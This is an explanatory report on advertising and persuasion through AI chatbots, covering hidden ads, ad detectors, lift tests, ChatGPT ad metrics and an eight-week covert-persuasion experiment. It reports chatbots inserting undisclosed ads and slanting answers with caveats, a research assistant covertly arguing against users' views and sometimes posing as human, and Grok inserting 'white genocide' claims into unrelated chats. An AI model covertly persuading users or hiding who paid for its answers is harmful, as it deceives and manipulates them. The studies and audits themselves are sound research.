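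People react less negatively to actual answers, at least while the ads are hidden. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an experiment with 179 people, participants rated answers containing undisclosed ads as more credible and helpful. When the chatbot disclosed its ads, participants found them manipulative and less trustworthy. A company that tracked only satisfaction ratings could therefore conclude that hidden ads improve its product.

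Disclosure also changes where people want an ad to appear. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 258 conversations and placed the same short ad at the start of the answer, early in it, late in it or at the end. People compared the versions in pairs, with the ad either labelled as sponsored or not. The researchers used these comparisons to calculate a score for each position. The four scores add up to 1, so 0.25 means people neither favoured nor disfavoured a position.

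| Position of the ad | Overall preference, no label | Overall preference, label | Likelihood of a click, no label | Likelihood of a click, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 | 0.199 | not reported here |
| End of the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 | 0.325 | 0.369 |

People preferred an unlabelled ad late in the answer, where it reads as part of the text, but a labelled ad at the end. When asked which ad they would click if they had to choose, they favoured the end whether or not the ad was labelled. A platform that labels its ads therefore has little reason to put them inside the answer, because the end suits both readers and advertisers. The experiment recorded which ad people said they would click, not real clicks. The rest of the answer was the same in every version, so the experiment doesn't cover answers that a sponsor has slanted.

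### Software that looks for ads

Software might find ads in answers that people overlook. *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024) describes an early attempt to detect them. GPT-4 inserted ads into answers from Microsoft Copilot and YouChat, and small language models trained to detect ads identified them reliably. The models also flagged some ordinary answers as ads, often because those answers reused promotional text from a brand's website.

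Advertisers could try to evade such software by changing the style of their ads. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* tested this with ads that ranged from open promotion to a passing mention. The best detector still found about 99 percent of the covert ads written by newer models. A much simpler kind of program, which could run easily on a phone, found only 43 percent.

If hidden ads were rare, a noticeable share of even the best detector's warnings would be false alarms. Its results imply that it wrongly flags about 2 in 1,000 clean answers. If 100 answers in 10,000 contained a hidden ad, it would find about 99 of them and also flag about 20 clean ones, so roughly one warning in six would be wrong.

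A harder problem is that all these test ads were added to existing answers. A detector learns to recognise promotional passages, but the e-book chatbots got much of their effect from caveats and short descriptions of unsponsored books, which promote nothing. A single answer may not contain enough evidence to distinguish a paid caveat from an honest one.

### What a label can cover

The e-book experiment is the most direct test of whether labels protect people from a persuasive assistant. Labels and a warning together reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, but this was not statistically significant. Given the standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 12 points. The labelled and unlabelled versions were also tested in separate experiments about two weeks apart, which makes the comparison less reliable than one within a single experiment.

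Someone who sees the label, likes the description and takes the free book anyway may have made a good decision, since labels aren't meant to stop people from choosing sponsored products. But the label marked only the sponsored book and didn't show that the chatbot had added caveats to the other four or described them in fewer words. The chatbot behaved almost the same with labels as without, and it sometimes presented sponsorship as a mark of quality.

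A label works best when it covers everything the sponsor paid for. Xu and colleagues propose a system like this, where the assistant first writes its answer without any commercial influence and the platform then inserts fixed, clearly marked ads between the passages. The platform can screen these ads in advance.

When the sponsor's influence affects the whole answer, an honest label would have to cover all of it, including the parts about competitors. Even then, the commuter would learn that someone had paid but not how the payment had changed the answer. Finding that out would require running the same request with and without the sponsor's instruction and comparing the results, as in Qiu and Mei's formula. The platform can easily do this, and an outside auditor could do it with access to the instructions, but the commuter can't because they see only one answer.

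## How advertisers find out whether an ad worked

A headphone maker that advertises in ChatGPT can't tell from its sales records which customers would have bought without the ad. Most advertisers deal with this by crediting sales to ads according to a fixed rule, a practice called attribution. A lift test, which withholds the ad from some people at random, is more reliable but much harder to carry out.

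### Crediting a sale to the last ad

A common attribution rule gives all the credit for a sale to the last ad the customer clicked before buying. Some reports also credit an ad that the customer saw but didn't click. Suppose someone reads a review, decides on a pair of headphones, types the brand's name into a search engine and clicks the ad at the top of the results. The last-click rule credits that ad with the whole sale, although the customer had already decided on the headphones.

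Attribution overstates an ad's effect most when the ad reaches people who are about to buy, and advertisers pay extra to reach exactly those people. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, consider an ad that costs half a cent to show, for a product that earns the seller $30 per sale. The ad breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000. Suppose 0.5 percent of the public would buy the product without seeing the ad, compared with 0.55 percent of the people the advertiser targets. Among 6,000 targeted people, there will be three extra buyers because of the targeting and one because of the ad. Comparing them with people who didn't see the ad would show four extra buyers and overstate the ad's effect fourfold. Lewis and Rao put the bias at 600 times the true effect, but that requires the targeted people to be 10 percentage points more likely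 to buy, a much larger gap than in this example.

Attribution can also miss sales. A commuter may see an ad on a phone and buy the headphones in a shop a week later, and no report will link the sale to the ad.

Analysts try to remove the bias by comparing people of similar age, income and past purchases, but they rarely know who has just decided to buy headphones. Gordon and colleagues (2019) compared such methods with randomised experiments. The online textbook chapter *Advertising* cites their work as part of the evidence that people who see ads differ so much from those who don't that non-experimental estimates are unreliable.

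### A lift test in numbers

Suppose the headphone maker picks two million people and randomly makes half of them eligible for its ad. The numbers are invented.

| Group | People | Buyers | Share who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for the ad | 1,000,000 | 5,500 | 0.55% |
| Ad withheld | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.50% |

The ad caused about 500 sales, a lift of 10 percent. If 1,500 of the buyers had clicked on the ad, an attribution report would credit it with 1,500 sales. If the ad cost $30,000 and the profit on each pair was $50, the attribution report would show a gain of $45,000, while the lift test would show a loss of $5,000.

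The maker has to count everyone in the first group, including people who never saw the ad. Those who saw it probably use ChatGPT more or ask about products more often, so comparing only them with the second group would bring back the bias.

Even with two million people, the test doesn't show whether the ad made money. Chance alone could plausibly move the result by 200 sales in either direction, so the true number could be anywhere from 300 to 700. At 300 sales the maker would have lost $15,000, and at 700 it would have made $5,000.

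### Why small effects are hard to prove

A standard formula gives the number of people a test needs in each group:

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share of people who buy without the ad, and d is the difference the advertiser hopes to detect. The factor of 16 is set so that the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of d at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If 0.5 percent of people buy without the ad and the ad raises that share by a twentieth, to 0.525 percent, then d is 0.00025 and the test needs about 1.3 million people per group.

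| Relative lift | Share who buy with the ad | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6% | 80,000 |
| 10% | 0.55% | 320,000 |
| 5% | 0.525% | 1.3 million |
| 1% | 0.505% | 32 million |

Halving the lift quadruples the number of people, because d is squared.

Proving that an ad made money is even harder, because customers spend very different amounts. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large online ad experiments with American retailers and brokerages, which together spent $2.8 million. Most reached millions of customers, yet the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser with such a result might know only that its return was somewhere between a 40 percent loss and a 60 percent gain.

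The earlier version of the paper gives the example of a typical retail campaign that cost 14 cents per person. At a profit margin of 50 percent, the campaign had to raise average spending by 35 cents to earn a 25 percent return. Average spending was $7, but the standard deviation was $75, because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot. A test on two million people would very probably detect that the campaign had some effect, but a test on 200,000 would miss the effect 74 percent of the time. An advertiser would typically need hundreds of millions of person-weeks of data to tell a return of 15 percent from a loss of 5 percent.

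Lewis and Rao also note that a test that is too small tends to exaggerate any effect it finds, because only an unusually high estimate can reach statistical significance. They warn that their results may not apply to small companies or new products. When a brand has few existing sales, the extra sales from an ad are easier to detect.

### What ordinary advertising achieves

An AI ad has to outperform the advertising that companies already buy, and television ads typically raise sales very little. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, estimated how television advertising affected the sales of 288 brands of packaged consumer goods. They measured the effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in current and future sales from a 1 percent increase in advertising. The median was 0.014, so a typical brand that doubled its advertising would sell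 only about 1 percent more. Two thirds of the estimates were not statistically different from zero.

Effects this small rarely cover the cost of the advertising. A brand with $100 million in sales, a profit margin of 40 percent and an advertising budget of $2 million would spend $20,000 to advertise 1 percent more, and would gain $14,000 in sales, or $5,600 in profit. Shapiro and colleagues found that more than 80 percent of brands lost money on the last dollars they spent on advertising, and that only a third earned more with their whole advertising schedule than they would have without any.

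The study relied on the way American companies buy television time rather than on a randomised experiment. Companies buy much of that time months ahead and in bulk, so the exact week and place of an ad are partly accidental. If advertisers still managed to put ads where sales were about to rise, the true effects are even smaller than the study's estimates. Earlier reviews of published research had found an average elasticity above 0.15, compared with 0.023 in this study. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that journals favoured striking results and that some studies didn't adjust enough for targeting. They consider randomised household experiments from the 1980s a better comparison, and those gave an average of 0.05 for established products.

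The online retailer's chatbot did far better, raising sales per shopper by 16.3 percent, but it served people who had asked for help, while most people who see a television ad for soup aren't thinking about soup. It is probably fairer to compare an ad in ChatGPT with a search ad, which also reaches people while they are looking for something.

### What ChatGPT advertisers can measure

OpenAI's first advertisers got little more than counts of impressions and clicks. By early May 2026, OpenAI had added a pixel, a small piece of code that reports purchases on the advertiser's website, and a Conversions API, which lets the advertiser's computers send the same information. Advertisers receive only totals, according to OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026).

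Some agencies were satisfied, including Impressive, whose Sebastian Bonnet said that it could now track clicks and conversions for each brand and region and make "a real performance case" to clients, according to AdNews' *Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap*. These tools close the gap in attribution by showing which customers bought after an ad, but they don't show whether the ad caused the purchase.

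On 5 October OpenAI named 20 outside companies that help advertisers measure results. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI gains 20 measurement partners for ChatGPT Ads*, writes that most of them transfer sales data or attribute sales to ads, and that reports can now credit an ad with a purchase even if the customer never clicked on it. These reports will include some sales that click-based reports miss, but they will also credit ads with purchases by people who barely noticed the ads.

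Three of the companies, Haus, Measured and WorkMagic, are working with OpenAI on regional lift tests, which change the advertising in some parts of a country and leave the rest as a control. These tests also count purchases in physical shops and don't require tracking individuals. But a country has far fewer regions than people, and a local heatwave or a rival's sale can distort the result. OpenAI describes its work on lift as "still in its early stages". It could in principle run much more precise tests by withholding ads from randomly chosen users, since 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

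Advertisers also can't see which search queries OpenAI's system matches to their ads, according to *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026). This protects users' privacy, but it also means the headphone maker can't tell whether its ad appeared to people comparing brands or to people who had already asked where to buy its headphones.

### The evidence on ChatGPT's ads so far

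OpenAI published several early results with its list of partners. DV Rockerbox, one of the measurement companies, found that WeightWatchers paid 15.3 percent less per new customer through ChatGPT than it did on average through search ads. That figure is based on attribution, so it could reflect where the ads appeared as much as what they achieved. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* reports that another partner, Triple Whale, found that 93 percent of the visitors Portland Leather got from ChatGPT ads were new. New visitors are less likely to have been heading to the shop anyway, but the figure doesn't measure how many of them bought something.

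The remaining result does come from measuring lift. WorkMagic reported a statistically significant lift for the wellness brand Dose, with 67 percent of the extra purchases coming from new customers. This appears to be the only public lift result for ads in an AI assistant, and it doesn't include the size of the lift. Rijo points out that OpenAI chose which results to feature and that they lack spending, dates and sample sizes. If the test was small, its result may be exaggerated in the way Lewis and Rao describe. For AI-written ads, Meta's large test of AdLlama was randomised, but it measured clicks, not sales.

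Independent figures are less favourable. In an October 2026 working paper, Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze studied ChatGPT's country-by-country introduction of ads, using sales data from 1,898 online shops. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo 2026) summarises their results for American traffic and reports that the largest publicly known account paid $1.72 per click. A shop that paid this much and earned the average $0.89 per visit would get back 52 cents in sales for each dollar of advertising, before paying for the goods. To match the return on Google's search ads, a ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26.

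These figures don't measure lift either, and they may overstate Google's advantage. Many people who click on a search ad have typed in the name of the shop and would have found it without the ad. If 60 percent of the revenue from Google's ads would have come in anyway, but only 20 percent of the revenue from ChatGPT's, then Google's ads would have caused $0.98 of sales per visit and ChatGPT's $0.71, a much smaller gap. The real shares are unknown. The data also end on 22 August, before OpenAI introduced visual ads and Sponsored Agents.

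Kaiser and Schulze come closer to measuring cause and effect, though on a different question. OpenAI didn't show ads in the European Union until 24 August, so they used it as a control group for the countries that got ads earlier. They estimate that free visits to shops from ChatGPT's ordinary links fell by 6 to 8 percent when ads arrived. One possible reason is that some people clicked on an ad instead of a free link. If so, an attribution report would credit the ad with sales that the shop could have had without paying for an ad.

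Southern's *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S* (2026) reports that most advertisers saw no sales from ChatGPT ad visits. Agencies had been complaining since the summer. One of them, Choice OMG in Edmonton, ran a small campaign in two Canadian provinces and found no interested buyers, according to MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing* (2026). MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that agencies complained on LinkedIn days before OpenAI announced that its ad business had reached an annualised $1 billion.

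However, a campaign without sales is weak evidence that the ads failed. If one click in a hundred leads to a purchase, an advertiser that buys 50 clicks has a 61 percent chance of selling nothing. Axios reports that OpenAI dropped its $50,000 minimum in May. This let in many advertisers whose campaigns are too small to show whether the ads worked. The complaints are compatible with the growing revenue because advertisers can keep testing a new channel for months before they know whether it is profitable.

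### How the metric decides what gets bought

The measure an advertiser uses also affects whom it tries to persuade. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the headphone maker can show its ad either to a thousand people who ask where to buy its headphones or to a thousand who are comparing several brands. The attribution rule credits the ad with every purchase that follows it.

| What people ask | Would buy anyway | Buy after the ad | Credited to the ad | Caused by the ad |
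|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to buy this brand | 100 | 110 | 110 | 10 |
| Which brand is best | 10 | 30 | 30 | 20 |

A maker that judges its ads by attribution will spend its money on the first audience, where the ad needs to do little more than provide a link. One that judges them by lift will choose the second, where the ad has to give people a reason to prefer its headphones. An automated system that learns from attributed purchases can shift spending towards the first audience without anyone deciding to. This matters for ChatGPT because OpenAI now offers campaigns that aim for conversions. eMarketer's *ChatGPT ads shift from clicks to conversions* describes this offering as a response to advertisers' concerns about limited performance data.

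Paying by the click rewards ads that attract clicks, whether or not those clicks lead to sales. A vague promise can attract more of them than a plain description that lets uninterested people move on. OpenAI argues that a click in ChatGPT is a meaningful signal because people there are often comparing options or deciding what to do, and its advertising chief, Asad Awan, says that charging by the click gives OpenAI itself a reason to improve relevance, according to AdExchanger's *Will OpenAI's new measurement tools and ads manager prove its worth*. Clicks are popular partly because they are more common than purchases, so advertisers can test ads on fewer people. With a click rate of 1.5 percent, an advertiser needs about 420,000 people per group to detect a relative improvement of 5 percent, about a third of the number it needs when 0.5 percent of people buy.

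The length of a lift test also affects which ads appear to work. Suppose an ad says that a sale ends tonight and persuades 100 people to buy this week instead of next month. A one-week test would show 100 extra sales, but a three-month test would show none. Short tests therefore favour ads that create urgency, including false urgency. A longer test that subtracts returns favours ads that customers still agree with after using the product, but it costs more and delays the result.

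The people who choose the metric may not want the strictest one. A platform sells more ads when its reports credit the ads with more sales, and Shapiro and colleagues suggest that some managers keep paying for unprofitable advertising because proof that it failed would hurt their careers. A marketing manager defending a budget would rather present an attribution report showing a $45,000 profit than a lift test showing a $5,000 loss.

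## How many people AI persuasion can reach

A salesperson who speaks with eight customers an hour can hold 64 conversations in an eight-hour day. At that rate, a business would need more than 3,000 salespeople to talk to a million people in a five-day week. The professional canvassers in the 2026 contests against AI had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public in their careers.

ChatGPT offers advertisers a large but not unprecedented audience. More than 1.2 billion people use it each week, according to *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, OpenAI's October 2026 announcement that ads would run in 89 countries. Facebook passed 3 billion monthly users in 2023, and about 128 million Americans watched the 2025 Super Bowl, by Nielsen's count.

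### Who sees ads and who is shopping

ChatGPT still shows ads only on its Free and Go plans, which most of its users are on, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). In February 2026 ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers, according to Elogic's *ChatGPT Commerce*, so more than nine in ten users paid nothing. Some of them see no ads because they are under 18 or live outside the 89 countries where ChatGPT shows ads.

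Counts of how often the other users see ads vary widely. Robinson found ads in 6.7 percent of responses to prompts about games in June, while *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports ads in 47 percent of whole conversations about games in September. Long conversations could explain the gap, because about nine responses would be enough to reach 47 percent if each had a 6.7 percent chance of carrying an ad. OpenAI may also have shown more ads by September. The academic audit with 91 simulated users collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations, or about three per hundred.

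Communicate Online also reports that, in that audit, the odds of seeing an ad fell by 2 percent for every extra $1,000 of household income associated with an account. At that rate, an extra $50,000 would reduce the odds by almost two thirds.

Far fewer people discuss a purchase with ChatGPT on a given day than open it. Profound's *Commercial conversations in ChatGPT more than doubled in a year* estimates that commercial conversations reached 19.2 percent of the total in 2026, or 0.54 per active user per week. With 1.2 billion users, that would be about 650 million a week, which would take two million salespeople to hold. Elogic, crediting OpenAI's research, puts the share much lower, at 2 percent of queries, or about 50 million a day. The two estimates are closer in volume than in share. Fifty million queries a day is about 18 billion a year, compared with Profound's 28 billion conversations.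 Profound counts whole conversations, which can contain many queries, and "commercial" probably covers more than shopping.

No single seller can use all of these conversations. If one in 2,000 commercial conversations were about headphones, a headphone maker could compete for about 325,000 a week.

People who see ads on ChatGPT mostly use it outside work. In September 2026, about three quarters of requests on the Free plan and 57.6 percent on Go were unrelated to work, according to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026). The figures come from OpenAI's automated classification of a million messages a month. This audience should suit advertisers of consumer products, such as headphones, better than advertisers of business products, such as accounting software.

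### The attention limit

A new persuasive chatbot starts with no users. In the summer of 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla emailed 4.97 million American voters to invite them to a paid study of an AI assistant (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled, 4,423 people in all. The study took about three months, so more people might agree to a single short conversation, but most people ignore such invitations.

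A chatbot that is very persuasive in an experiment may have little influence outside it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 participants that leading chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But most research on AI persuasion relies on what *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) calls "enforced exposure", in which researchers make sure that participants receive the message.

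Suppose a campaign wants to reach a million voters. An advertisement that they all see and that raises support by half a percentage point wins 5,000 supporters. A chatbot that raises support by 10 points among the people who talk to it wins only 100 if one voter in a thousand agrees to do so. To match the advertisement, it would need 5 percent of the voters to take part. Those who agree may also be harder to persuade, because people who like to discuss politics tend to have firm opinions.

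The owner of a popular assistant already has an audience, but the subject still has to come up in conversation. That is much easier for a seller than for a political campaign. OpenAI describes users who arrive with a decision to make, such as which software to choose or how to plan a renovation. Politics comes up much less often. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in only one in 10,000.

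### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

An assistant could also raise a subject without being asked. To test the effect of this, Velez and colleagues built an assistant with web search, voice and image features like those of commercial products. Each user chose whether it ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. Participants spent four weeks getting to know it, and the researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

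For the next eight weeks, the assistant covertly argued with the 1,422 people in the first group about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. When a conversation touched on jobs, money or taxes, the assistant was to add a sentence or two against the participant's existing view of the policy, at most once per conversation. The 1,106 people in the control group used the same assistant without this instruction. The remaining 632 did too, but at the end they also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

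The table gives the effects with their 95 percent confidence intervals. The last row treats answers about a payment of $1,500 a month as votes on a ballot proposal.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Opinion, on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Votes on the proposal | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

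The covert effect on opinion only just reached statistical significance, and the effect on votes could easily be zero. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and showed no clear sign of a gradual build-up.

The effect was weak partly because of a lack of exposure. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and after five weeks it had done so with a third of the group. The researchers then put an economic news story and suggestions for economic topics on everyone's home page, which raised the share to only 60 percent by the end.

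The covert message also had a weak effect on the people who heard it. Being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives about 0.07 for the people the message reached, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Missed exposure therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and weaker persuasion a factor of about five. The covert remarks about basic income typically came to 54 words per conversation, against 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

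The difference in timing probably exaggerates the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many covert remarks were days or weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two fifths of the open conversation's effect. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign when the openings occurred. They cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift would have lasted. In the earlier contests with debaters and canvassers, most of the AI's effect disappeared within months.

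The models were capable of persuasion. In a separate test with 1,000 people, a single conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. In another test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant while it quietly favoured one side. Their opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. Even covert persuasion can apparently have a moderate effect when the whole conversation is about the subject.

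Some participants sensed what was happening. The covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, but its members sent about as many messages as the control group.

The researchers made covert persuasion easier than it would normally be by choosing a subject on which few Americans have firm views and paying participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. But they also deliberately kept the instruction restrained and did no special training for persuasion, and participants knew that they might encounter persuasive material, all of which made persuasion harder.

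The results suggest that a company can't change many minds by inserting brief remarks into unrelated conversations. They are much weaker evidence about shopping, where the user raises the subject and wants a recommendation. The persuasive e-book chatbots had full conversations about books with people who were about to choose one. An assistant that mentioned headphones during chats about tax returns would be closer to the covert experiment.

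Velez and colleagues note that even a 1-point shift could decide a close election. But an operator seeking votes for basic income couldn't expect a gain that large, because most participants already supported the policy. Only about a third opposed it, and arguing with the rest would win few new votes.

### AI-made political advertisements

Political campaigns can also use AI to make advertisements for existing channels, but they still have to pay to show them. Bailey and Torres put spending on online political advertising in the 2024 American election cycle at $1.9 billion.

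Suppose campaigns spent a tenth of that sum, $190 million, on showing AI-made advertisements. At $20 per thousand impressions, that would buy 9.5 billion, or roughly 35 for every American adult. It would buy as many for advertisements made by a film crew. AI lets a campaign produce more versions, and faster, but the campaign still has to pay to show each one.

In experiments by Argyle and colleagues, neither tailoring nor conversation clearly added much to a generic AI-written message. Campaigns may therefore lose little persuasive effect by using AI in one-way channels. Gupta (2026) reports in *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* that OpenAI keeps ads away from political conversations, so campaigns would have trouble buying the same reach in ChatGPT.

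### One setting for everyone

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A large group of human salespeople would be unlikely to develop the same odd habit overnight. If 10,000 shop assistants each have a favourite brand, their preferences largely cancel out across the country, whereas an operator who tilts an AI assistant towards one brand shifts every conversation in the same direction.

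A bias too small for any customer to notice can therefore still matter to a seller. If an assistant becomes 1 percentage point more likely to recommend a certain pair of headphones, it will recommend them 3,250 more times a week across the 325,000 weekly conversations in the earlier example. A customer who asks once can't detect the change, but a tester could by asking the same question 50,000 times before and after it.

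Velez and colleagues argue that such audits could expose covert persuasion, since the persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Audits work best if the chatbot treats everyone alike, but the one in their study argued for basic income with some people and against it with others, depending on each person's earlier answers. An auditor with a new account might miss a setting that applies only to certain users, and averaging over all users could hide influence that pushes different people in opposite directions.

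No company controls all AI conversations. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that ChatGPT's share of global users fell to 46.4 percent by the end of May 2026. It also reports that 60 percent of AI users turn to ChatGPT for shopping and 57 percent to Gemini. If both figures are shares of the same group, at least 17 percent use both for shopping and could compare their recommendations.

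### When persuaders compete

Competing messages can cancel out. Suppose 500 shoppers lean towards brand A's headphones and 500 towards brand B's, and each brand's sales agent wins over one in ten of the rival's shoppers it talks to. If both agents talk to everyone, each brand gains 50 customers and loses 50. If A's agent talks to everyone but B's reaches only 200 of the shoppers who lean towards A, A gains 50 and loses 20.

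Two AI companies that reach the same number of people may not persuade the same number, because some models are more persuasive than others. In Chen, Kalla and Le's benchmark, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive of those tested. A company with a less persuasive model would have to reach more people to persuade as many.

An assistant's operator can also prevent the competition, because it decides whose message appears. A maker that loses the auction for the space under an answer cannot reply in that conversation. Its case reaches the commuter only if the assistant mentions it or the commuter looks elsewhere.

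Rival sellers can also persuade people of the same thing. Both headphone makers want the commuter to believe that a noisy train is a good reason to buy new headphones, so their arguments for buying a pair add up even when their arguments about brands cancel out. A researcher who compared only the brands' market shares would miss this effect. To find it, the researcher would have to withhold both makers' messages from a random group and compare how many people bought headphones of any brand with and without the messages.

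## What it costs to persuade one person

A conversation can persuade a larger share of people than an advertisement and still be the more expensive way to win each of them, because it costs more to arrange. The formula that takes account of both is

cost per persuaded person = cost of one exposure ÷ treatment effect

If an advertisement costs 5 cents per viewer and raises support for a policy by a tenth of a percentage point, winning one supporter takes a thousand viewers and $50. A $3 conversation that raises support by 10 points wins one supporter for $30. The cost and the effect have to be measured for the same event. Dividing the price of an impression by the effect on people who watched the whole video understates the cost of persuasion, because many impressions go to people who look away.

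### Chatbots against campaign videos

The most complete estimate for AI comes from the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* published in 2026. It combines two survey experiments totaling 10,417 participants with a small test of what it costs to get people to talk to a chatbot.

The first experiment, on in-state college tuition, was described earlier and compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video of a teacher. The chatbot's instructions, based on training materials for human canvassers, were to keep each message under 60 words, ask questions and show compassion. It posed as a human with half of its partners, which made no measurable difference. The chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point scale that averaged three policy questions, and the video moved it by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20 points.

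Campaigns rarely get three minutes of a voter's time, so the second experiment used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It also used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and covered two more issues. The table shows the increase in support relative to a placebo, in percentage points.

| Position argued for | Chatbot | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| In-state tuition for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 | 19.1 |
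| No increase in the minimum wage to $15 | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| Transgender people's choice of restroom | 6.0 | 9.8 |

Across the three issues, the chatbot and the advertisements were equally persuasive on this measure, but the advertisements did slightly better on the full five-point scale.

Newer models beat advertisements in the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues. Four models raised support for in-state tuition by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also raised support by 20.3 points in the earlier study. The gap opened because the video did worse. The two studies drew different samples, so this comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that conversations with a chatbot became much more persuasive between them.

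### Buying a conversation

Chen and colleagues priced the video by asking political practitioners what unskippable YouTube ads had cost during the 2024 election. The practitioners put it at about $50 per thousand impressions, or 5 cents each.

Nobody sells chatbot conversations by the thousand, so the researchers paid to recruit people themselves. In February 2025 they spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot. The next month the researchers offered a $1 gift card. 8,253 people saw the invitation and 248 accepted it, of whom 102 typed at least one message and 73 typed two or more. The researchers paid for 168 gift cards, so at least 66 went to people who typed nothing. They also priced a conversation on the survey site Prolific.

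The researchers calculated the cost per supporter by dividing the cost of a conversation by 0.05, because about 5 percentage points of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks.

| Way of finding people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 gift card | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

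*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the range in the published version as $48 to $75. The $53 figure counts everyone who typed at least once. If we count only the 73 people who typed twice as having had a real conversation, it rises to $73. The stricter count is probably fairer, because participants in the experiments typically wrote four messages.

The estimate also depends on the choice of 5 points, which is close to the average over the three policy questions. The effect on the tuition question alone was 6.9 points after five weeks, which would lower the range to between $35 and $53 per supporter. That effect has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 4 to 10 points. At $3.68 per conversation, each supporter would then cost between $37 and $97. A campaign that needed people to agree only on the day of the conversation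 would pay $18 to $28 per supporter, based on the immediate effect of 13 points.

The study counts people whose stated support for an immigration policy changed. It sometimes calls them "votes", though they may not act on that change at an election.

### The assumption behind the ranking

The video would cost $1 per supporter gained if each viewing cost 5 cents and had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues estimated $100 because they assumed that only 1 percent of the effect would survive outside a survey.

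The researchers had good reason to reduce the survey effect. Participants had to stay on the page with the video and were told to pay close attention, while a YouTube viewer may not be watching. To estimate the reduction, the researchers asked 17 academics and campaign practitioners what share of a 16-point survey effect would remain one day after people saw the video as a YouTube advertisement. The 12 who replied gave answers from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14 percent. The researchers used the 1 percent figure, arguing that real campaigns often have minimal effects and that experts tend to overestimate persuasion.

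They did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. The table shows what happens to the two prices under other assumptions.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Video 1%, chatbot 100% (the study's choice) | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| Video 14%, chatbot 100% | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| Video 14%, chatbot 50% | $7 | $96 to $147 |
| Video 14%, chatbot 14% | $7 | $340 to $525 |

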